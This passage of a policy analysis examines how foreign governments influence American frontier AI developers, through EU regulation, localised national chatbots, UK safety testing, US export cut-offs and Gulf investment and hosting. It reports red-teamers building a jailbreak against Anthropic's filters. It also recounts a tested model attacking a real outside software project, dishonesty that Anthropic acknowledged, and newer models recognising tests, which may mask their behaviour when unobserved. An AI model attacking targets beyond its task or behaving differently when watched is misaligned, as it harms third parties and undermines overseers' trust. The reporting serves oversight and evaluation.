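This protects the government's control over answers inside China, but it gives up most of the leverage a large market usually provides. Beijing could still offer market access in return for changes. Google worked on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until employees and members of Congress objected in 2018. A similar deal over a frontier model would now face stronger opposition in Washington, and OpenAI and Anthropic themselves restrict access from China.

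### American pressure on European rules

The US government has tried to weaken Europe's digital rules since early 2025. That April, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. When the Commission published the list of signatories in August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Later that month, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

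The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, amid this pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was a concession. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that European businesses and member states had also asked for a delay. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role and left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. A concession meant to protect OpenAI and Google would probably have postponed those duties.

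The US government has also pressured the companies. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies about European and British online rules. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government might break American law. As theory predicts, he objected to effects on Americans and did not tell the companies to disobey those rules in Europe.

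American pressure has not removed the EU's power over frontier models, and the Commission began enforcing its rules on schedule. The pressure may have made officials more cautious about using that power. By November, the EU had still not persuaded Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A large fine on an American developer could also lead to retaliatory tariffs. The lack of fines so far is consistent with such caution, but it would also be normal for a small office four months into its first cases.

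## Access agreements: national versions, foreign testing and the June 2026 cut-off

Few governments have the EU's market or its legal powers, but any government can ask a developer for an agreement. Some have asked for a version of a model adapted to their country, and others to test models before public release. Developers are free to refuse, so these agreements are a fair guide to what they will give without being threatened.

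OpenAI handles many such requests through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025 to help governments build data centres and AI services. It planned ten projects for the first phase. The programme is also meant to serve American interests. In a paper on its approach to security, OpenAI's principles include building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The U.S. government had a say from the beginning in at least the first partnership, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI developed it "in close coordination with the U.S. government", according to the company's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

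### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Semafor, 6 February) that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, to build a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told the news site that the version was for the UAE government to use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

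This is unusually direct evidence that a foreign state hoped for an agreement that would make a closed frontier model take its side in politics. But it comes from one unnamed person, who described what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI had accepted. The two sides were still working out the details.

OpenAI planned to adjust the existing model through post-training, because retraining it would have cost too much. The Emirati version would therefore keep whatever the global model had learned about the UAE in pretraining, including from foreign newspapers. Post-training could teach it to soften or avoid that material, but a determined user might still get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's restrictions.

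OpenAI also said it would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE. The company planned to restrict answers when Emirati law prohibits the content, and to tell the user. In a hypothetical example from Albergotti, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law.

### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

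OpenAI published its localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the same day. Some of the policy's promises apply to every use of OpenAI's models, and others only to products OpenAI provides directly to consumers. The table combines the policy with the October 2025 version of the Model Spec.

| Promise | Consumer ChatGPT | Versions run for organisations, or built through the API |
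|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No use for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life | Binding | Binding |
| Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Binding | Encouraged |
| The answer tells the user what type of information the law removed, and why | Binding | Encouraged |
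| The answer identifies any information added | Binding | Encouraged |

A ChatGPT for Emirati civil servants almost certainly belongs in the right-hand column. OpenAI encourages the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, like API customers, to follow the consumer principles but does not require it, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases". A government version could therefore describe the monarchy as the monarchy would like without breaking the consumer promises. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a flattering account of a royal family counts as manipulation.

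If only officials used this version, it would reach few people, and they would know they work for the government. It would matter more if the government used the same model to power a public website. OpenAI responds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That is true only while those products remain available in the country and people know that their answers differ from the government version's.

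OpenAI's promises to consumers also allow a government some influence, because they make an exception for legal compliance. Suppose an answer about a disputed law would normally give two arguments for it and three against, and local law forbids showing the three. The user would see the two arguments for the law, both accurate, and a notice stating what type of material was removed and why. The balance of the answer would have changed, even though OpenAI promises that localisation cannot change it.

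A notice is still much better than silence because it lets users look elsewhere and lets researchers count the omissions by asking the same question from several countries. It also embarrasses the government that demanded the omission, which may discourage some demands. However, the promise covers only content that OpenAI omits because of legal requirements. The refusals the Oversight Board recorded, such as refusals to write flyers against the Thai king, would carry no notice if they came from a model's general caution.

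### What Abu Dhabi has received since

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules. The pilot already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that a senior official said this partnership began early in 2026.

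The other agreements cover investment and energy. They also include a five-year deal under which Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will help bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE. The permit system runs in data centres inside the country.

These announcements show that the relationship survived the publicity, but not whether OpenAI finished the version that Semafor described or how that version handles questions about the monarchy. Checking permits for imported food doesn't require a model to follow a political line. Abu Dhabi has also avoided relying on one supplier. Its Department of Government Enablement, which runs the permit project, made Microsoft 365 Copilot the standard AI tool for government staff, with all processing inside the UAE. A second supplier should strengthen the emirate's position in negotiations, though less than it seems, because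 Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models.

### Estonia's version for schools

The localisation policy names only one pilot, a ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which is much better documented than the Emirati version. The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme funded half by the education ministry and half by private companies. Estonia originally planned to give 20,000 students AI learning tools in September 2025 and opened negotiations with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the EU's network on education policy. OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, along with technical support.

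The Estonians then had it changed. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Estonian educational psychologists developed 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme keeps testing the app against them and adjusting it. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

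Estonia treated two further conditions as non-negotiable. Nobody may use the students' conversations to train the underlying model, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs and direct the student to Estonian support services. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* quotes AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, on why this needed work. A model that tells a distressed teenager in Tallinn to call 911 is no help, because Estonia's emergency number is 112. Visak says safety rules for under-18s are something "we're pushing our partners to really think about".

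Estonia got all this even though it has only about a million Estonian speakers and could hardly threaten OpenAI's revenue. The changes came late in production and affected only Estonian schools, so they placed little burden on OpenAI. In return, the company got a national showcase and a large study of how students learn with its product. None of the changes required OpenAI to alter its model's answers on any political subject. A small state can evidently get a good deal of localisation if it asks for changes the developer doesn't mind making.

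The rollout has been slower and less popular than planned. Students only got access in late January 2026, mainly because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. By March, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, a figure that seems to include everyone with access.

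The students' average satisfaction was 3.07, against a target of 4.2, according to slides by Visak (2026). The app's net promoter score (the percentage of users who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who would not) was −27.5. 20% were promoters, so about 47.5% were detractors. Only 182 students rated the app, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report on AI in schools that OpenAI published in November. Estonia wanted the app to stop handing over answers, and some of these students may dislike it for doing so.

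Nobody knows yet whether students learn more with it. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, and its results were due late in 2026. OpenAI's November report contained no measurements of learning, but it advised governments to arrange independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto.

Estonia has also considered how the agreement might let a foreign company influence Estonians. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from ethicists at the University of Tartu, who finished it in June 2026. One of their 12 risks is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside provider passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Other risks are that the provider raises its prices or the service fails. The ethicists also list building an app in Estonia as a risk, because it might be worse and less secure.

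Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, the UAE, Singapore and others have also joined OpenAI's education programme. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators have completed training to use AI. ChatGPT Edu is a subscription for organisations, so the consumer promises about facts and omissions do not apply to these versions either. That matters little in Estonia, where the press is free, but it could matter more in Kazakhstan, Jordan and the UAE. There is no public evidence that any of these three has asked for political changes to a classroom model.

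### Testing by a foreign institute

Britain has asked mainly for access to the models themselves. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has tested many American models. No British law requires developers to give it any access, so it depends on promises that companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and on later agreements with individual developers.

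The promises had little effect at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given the institute access to models before release. Anthropic then let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June launch, and later that year the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude and OpenAI's o1.

The institute's access depends on each agreement. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the company gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models trained not to refuse, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. With this access, which ordinary attackers lack, the testers could find weaknesses faster. Such testing doesn't require a copy of the weights, which the developer keeps.

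The institute has no legal power to delay a release. It gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix the problem, wait or go ahead. Developers usually launch a model soon after finishing it, so testers may find a serious weakness with only days left. They can keep testing after the launch, as they did with OpenAI's safeguards.

This lack of power may help the institute get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. If a company shows the AI Office a weakness, the office might later use it in a case against the company. The British institute cannot fine anyone, so a company risks less by being frank. RUSI also notes that there is no agreed definition of adequate access for outside testers. The EU's code of practice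 asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

### Changes that followed the tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described changes they had made because of government testing. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to fix its software, change how it enforced its policies or train its filters further. Anthropic let British and American testers attack the filters that guard its models against dangerous requests. The testers built a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request by disguising the conversation. Anthropic then redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak.

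These are the developers' own accounts, and both companies had reason to present the partnership as a success. Anthropic credits the government testers jointly, so it is unclear how much the British testers contributed. Even so, a foreign government's employees found faults and the developers changed their products. Unlike filters added for one country, these changes protected users everywhere, because a company has no reason to leave a known security hole open for customers elsewhere.

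This is influence with very little leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to find these weaknesses, and the institute did some of the work for free. The institute probably could not use its access to get something the companies did not want. Britain also has not tried to use this access to change the models' answers to political questions. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

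The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) is a harder case for a developer because it concerns the model's own conduct. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions, including one in which the model knew that its target was a real and unrelated person. The model was no less likely to attack in that condition, which weakens the explanation that it had mistaken a real target for part of an exercise.

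Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The institute could not force the company to admit this. But a developer that denies careful evidence published by a government body risks its reputation with customers and regulators, and Anthropic sells itself largely on safety.

It is less clear whether the evidence changed a model. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs also identified it as a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that don't look like tests. Anthropic may also have been working on the problem already. The institute ran the test with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. The test also shows that a foreign tester can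 make mistakes, since it could not have reached a real project without internet access.

A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for this sort of testing, in which developers show the US government certain advanced models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to RUSI, so a foreign institute can't tell from the order which ones the US government will see first.

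### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June, ten days after that order, the US government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for every customer. It had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, three days earlier.

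The government cited national security and was in dispute with Anthropic over a possible jailbreak. *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026), a commentary on the episode, cites press reports of another grievance, that Anthropic had without the administration's approval given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China. If those reports are right, a decision about one foreign customer contributed to all foreign customers losing access.

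In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", apparently more than 100 American companies and government agencies. About a week later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which became available again on 1 July to all customers, including those abroad. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the administration on the models' safeguards.

OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE, a risk analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

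### What allied governments said and could do

The US government did not consult its allies before acting against Anthropic, according to Nayyar. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 summit that month, called the controls "strictly nationalist" and warned that American suppliers could be switched off "from one day to the next". He asked democracies to settle such matters between governments. The European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty. The UAE's assistant foreign minister for science and technology, Omran Sharaf, was more cautious, telling Axios that it was "too early to tell" what the decision would mean for his country. He added that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to keep its position.

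Sharaf's remark points to the allies' best argument, since the Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI. They had few good options besides argument. A foreign government can order a developer to withdraw a model from its territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but it can't make the developer supply one that the home state has forbidden. The EU's power to take a model off the market therefore couldn't restore access to one that had already been withdrawn.

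European governments could have threatened to hold back something America needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, but that would have been an extreme response to a problem that might end within weeks. They could also have asked suppliers for stronger guarantees. Microsoft, for example, has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Such a case would probably have taken longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

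Governments can switch to other models, but the alternatives have drawbacks. European developers such as Mistral are much smaller than their American rivals, and Nayyar cites estimates that in mid-2025 the United States controlled 74% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and the EU 4.8%. Chinese models are cheaper and closer to the frontier, but their developers train them to comply with Chinese law. In July Reuters reported that Beijing had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government that moved from Anthropic to a Chinese service might therefore still risk being cut off. Downloaded models are safer in this respect, because nobody can recall them.

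No public evidence shows that allied pressure changed the outcome. Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the G7 summit. European leaders also met Trump alongside several AI companies, but RUSI says they did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. When the controls loosened, American organisations got Mythos 5 first, the opposite of what the allies wanted. The known conditions concerned safeguards and US government approval, and no ally is known to have set any of them.

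Foreign complaints might still have helped in private. When asked on 19 June, after the summit, whether he considered Anthropic a threat to national security, Trump replied "not now, but a week ago, maybe". But the order had also cut off American companies from the models, and they had more influence in Washington than Macron did. Their losses and Anthropic's new safeguards are enough to explain why the controls ended.

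Britain had regained some access by July, when its institute was testing Mythos 5 while the model was still open mainly to American organisations. The Americans or Anthropic must have decided that this foreign tester was worth including, perhaps because it supplies findings they can use. RUSI also describes longer-term responses, including an EU package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Projects of this size take months to prepare, so the cut-off probably strengthened the case for them without causing them.

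### The Paris Call

France continued to seek international commitments after the summit. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The companies promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

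The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the words "where appropriate" let a company decide when testing is needed. The promise requires little new from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already let the British institute test their models, but it might help a country without such an agreement ask for one. Google and Meta did not sign, though Google DeepMind already works with the British institute, so not signing doesn't mean a company refuses all foreign testing.

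The United States and China did not sign either. If Washington repeated its June order, the call would not oblige it to exempt foreign testers, and the American companies that signed would still have to obey the order.

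## Investment and hosting: what the financial record shows

Abu Dhabi is a customer of OpenAI and owns part of it through MGX, an investment firm the emirate set up. MGX also holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and state funds from Qatar and Saudi Arabia have invested in some of the same companies. Gulf states also host data centres for American developers, or plan to. As investors, governments can vote or withhold money, and hosting gives them physical power over the machines.

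### Who owns what

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded it with G42, the group that was negotiating the Emirati version of ChatGPT. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), so the same official oversees an investor in OpenAI and an OpenAI customer. MGX also turned to outside investors for its latest fund, which closed at $49 billion, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026).

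The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company owned entirely by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the Saudi fund.

The table combines an announcement by HUMAIN with four news reports: Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) and *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025), and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

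| Fund | Developer | Date | Total raised from all investors | The fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn | Co-leader |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | Co-leader |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | Participant |
| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | $20bn | Participant |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13bn | "Significant" investor |
| QIA | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | Participant |
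| QIA | xAI | September 2025 | $10bn | Participant |
| HUMAIN | xAI | Early 2026 | $20bn | $3bn |

Only the last row gives the amount a fund paid. The March deal was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, and MGX bought more Anthropic shares when Anthropic went public in November, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Governments outside the Gulf are also involved: Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led Anthropic's February round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

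MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably a small percentage of the company. At the closing price on the first day of trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. That was about 1.1% of Anthropic's value of around $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. The whole stake was worth more, because it also included the money MGX invested. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

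The funds' rights are less clear than their spending. HUMAIN described itself in its announcement as a "significant minority shareholder" and mentioned no board seat or veto. When MGX co-led Anthropic's February round, EnterpriseAM wrote that it was unclear whether MGX would get a board seat.

### What a billion dollars buys

Investors in the February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so $1 billion bought about 0.26% of the company. The share price had more than doubled by May and rose another 41% by the November listing, which would make the stake worth roughly $3.3 billion at the offering price.

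Investment in Anthropic bought almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock in the company's October filing. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

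If the 0.26% consisted of Class A shares, it would carry about 0.2% of the general vote. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to decide all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company.

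Ordinary shareholders do matter in the unusual case where most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. The founders' votes are then divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a state fund might help decide a close vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. A foreign government that wanted influence at Anthropic would therefore gain more by winning over a few founders than by buying shares.

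OpenAI and SpaceX also limit what an outside investor can do. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the business but could appoint and remove all its directors. Before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and controlled about 79% of its votes. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so HUMAIN's $3 billion would have been about 0.24% of it, a modest holding for a shareholder described as "significant".

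### Why Anthropic took Gulf money

Anthropic at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor. But it could not fully control who bought its shares from other owners. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, a company owned by Mubadala bought a large part of it. The Emirati property developer Hussain Sajwani paid $50 million for another part, which he now values at $3 billion (Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*).

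Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of policy in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but he distinguished between selling authoritarian governments a purely financial stake and letting them host large training clusters, which he still considered dangerous.

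Amodei also warned that a fund could gain soft power through an implied promise to invest again, which would make its later requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking whatever money Anthropic could get without such concessions and refusing if investors asked for more. Qatar's fund joined the next round less than two months later. The memo is unusually good evidence because a chief executive was telling his own staff how an investor without control could still influence the company, though it does not show that any investor tried to.

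### How money could matter without votes

A developer depends most on its investors when it needs another round of funding soon. In late 2026 Anthropic does not need one soon, so a threat by MGX not to invest in the next round would do it little harm. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Together that is nearly $250 billion, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September.

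Anthropic's position could weaken later, because it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it on computing. Revenue may cover much of this, but if growth slowed, the company would have to borrow or sell more shares, and a fund with tens of billions to spend would matter again. However, a listed company can also sell shares to the public. Institutional investors ordered about $400 billion of shares before the November sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*), so Anthropic had many alternatives to any single government.

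OpenAI is more exposed because it has not yet gone public. It recently cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A company that has to lower its valuation is less free to turn away a repeat investor like MGX.

Dependence on a few funders can also give those funders power, but Anthropic's biggest funders are American. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Amazon and Google could hurt Anthropic far more through these contracts than a shareholder with 1% could by selling its stake. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, but that having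 these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them. Most of the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately in November were its suppliers, and none was a Gulf fund (Anthropic (2026)).

A state can come closer to a supplier's position by hosting a data centre as well as investing. In November 2025, for example, HUMAIN and xAI agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia and to deploy Grok there, and HUMAIN later invested $3 billion in xAI. If the Saudi government disliked Grok's answers about the royal family, it could slow the data centre, restrict Grok in the kingdom or decline to invest again. Each threat would be modest for a company as large as SpaceX, but together they might be enough to persuade it to filter Grok's answers in Saudi Arabia.

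Investors that try to influence a model also risk losing money. MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion, so each 1% fall in the share price costs it more than $200 million. If the press learned that MGX had demanded flattering answers about Abu Dhabi, customers might leave, which would reduce the value of its stake. MGX has also backed three competing developers, which suggests that it mainly wants a share of whichever company succeeds. EnterpriseAM describes this as a neutral investor's approach.

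### How the United States screens foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law extended its authority to some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

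A small investment in such a company falls within this wider power if the investor gets a board seat or observer, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology or data. Avoiding a review is therefore one reason a state fund might give up all of these and accept a purely financial stake.

Notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, but one rule requires it when a foreign government holds at least 49% of an investor that is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a company of this type. At Anthropic, an investor would need about half of all Class A shares to get 25% of the general vote, and those shares would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Gulf funds' investments are far too small to trigger that rule.

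Once CFIUS accepts a full notice, it has 45 days for an initial review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation. It can approve the deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping the investor away from source code. Only the president can block a deal or, after it closes, order the investor to sell. Reviews are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the committee examined a stake or what conditions it set.

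The process protects American national security, a narrower aim than keeping models independent of foreign governments. Officials would worry about an investor who could copy a model's weights, but they might not object if the same investor persuaded the developer to make a chatbot more polite about a Gulf monarchy for users in that country. The US government also wants Gulf money. In February 2025 President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries that keep their distance from America's adversaries, and Bloomberg connects QIA's AI deals with Qatar's pledge to invest $500 billion in the United States. A fund that pressed a developer too hard could put its country's wider relationship with the United States at risk.

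### American models on Emirati machines

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, within a larger campus of up to five gigawatts. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. It has started to come online in phases, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

OpenAI separately lets some organisations in the UAE have their queries processed inside the country. According to Tbreak, this requires both storing customer data locally and running the model on chips in the UAE, so that prompts and responses stay there during processing. The UAE is one of three regions with this option, along with the United States and Europe. It is open to eligible business, education and API customers, but not to users of consumer ChatGPT.

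The service offers only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI might be keeping those out for security reasons, or it might not have set them up yet. Some processing, such as checking a user's identity, can still happen elsewhere.

Local processing changes the risks because a chip has to load a model's weights to run it. A working copy of GPT-5.2 must therefore be on machines in the UAE, though encryption and access controls can make it hard to extract. Having the machines on its territory doesn't by itself let the host government change the model's answers.

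### What a host government could do

A host government could cut the electricity, send police to seize the equipment or order the operator to hand over data. It could do any of this without owning shares, because it controls the territory.

Cutting the power would hurt the UAE first. The customers who require local processing are mainly Emirati public bodies and companies, whereas OpenAI could move much of its other work to data centres elsewhere. G42 would also be left with an expensive, idle campus. The threat would be more serious if OpenAI relied on Abu Dhabi for a large part of its worldwide capacity, or for training a new model on a tight schedule. Even then, cutting off one American customer would frighten other companies the government hoped to attract.

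Seizing the equipment would have a similar problem, since much of it would be Emirati property. The state would get valuable chips but lose American maintenance, software and future deliveries. It might also try to copy the models on the chips, but that would be theft more than bargaining.

A demand for data is more realistic because it takes little effort and can remain secret. If a ministry's prompts are stored in the UAE, the authorities there can order a local company to hand them over or seek access to the machines. Businesses and schools might then avoid asking the model about the government.

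The United States limits all of this mainly by controlling chip exports. Since 2023, exporting the most advanced chips to the UAE has required an American licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Because the campus is growing in phases, Washington can respond to a breach by refusing the next shipment. Abu Dhabi has accepted such conditions before. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

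The US government could also stop American developers from running their models in the UAE. In June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which showed that a state can host the hardware and still lose access to the model. The UAE could still run openly published models on the chips it already had, but the main attraction of hosting OpenAI was an American frontier model. The host therefore depends on the developer and the developer's home state at least as much as they depend on the host.

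Gulf investors also own data centres abroad. According to Varghese, MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, and MGX is developing a campus of up to three gigawatts in France with Mistral, which gets priority access, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. In these cases Abu Dhabi is a landlord but not the host state. It could bargain over rent or expansion, but American or French courts would settle disputes, and Abu Dhabi's police could not enter the buildings.

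### Looking for an effect on the models

In their accounts of the Gulf stakes, Semafor, Varghese and HUMAIN do not describe any investment that changed a model's behaviour. An investor could still have secretly obtained such a change.

The Emirati version of ChatGPT is the closest known case of foreign investment being linked to influence over a model. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42, which discussed the version with OpenAI, and MGX, which invested in OpenAI. The press reported the talks in February 2026, and MGX co-led OpenAI's funding round in March. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI already offered localised versions to governments that had invested nothing, such as Estonia's. An ordinary sale to a valuable customer is enough to explain OpenAI's interest.

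The best evidence of influence would be an investment contract or internal message that made money conditional on a model's answers. Without one, researchers could compare developers. HUMAIN invested in xAI and is not known to have invested in Anthropic, so a Saudi demand should affect Grok's answers about Saudi Arabia more than Claude's. Researchers could ask both models the same questions before and after the investment, including some about Kuwait or Oman to check whether the models had become more polite about Gulf monarchies in general. A shift that appeared only in Grok, only on Saudi subjects and soon after the deal would be hard to explain by chance.

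Even that would not be proof, because developers often replace their models and a new one may differ for many reasons. xAI might also soften Grok's answers on its own initiative to protect its data centre project, which would still be a form of Saudi influence even though the Saudi government had not asked for it.

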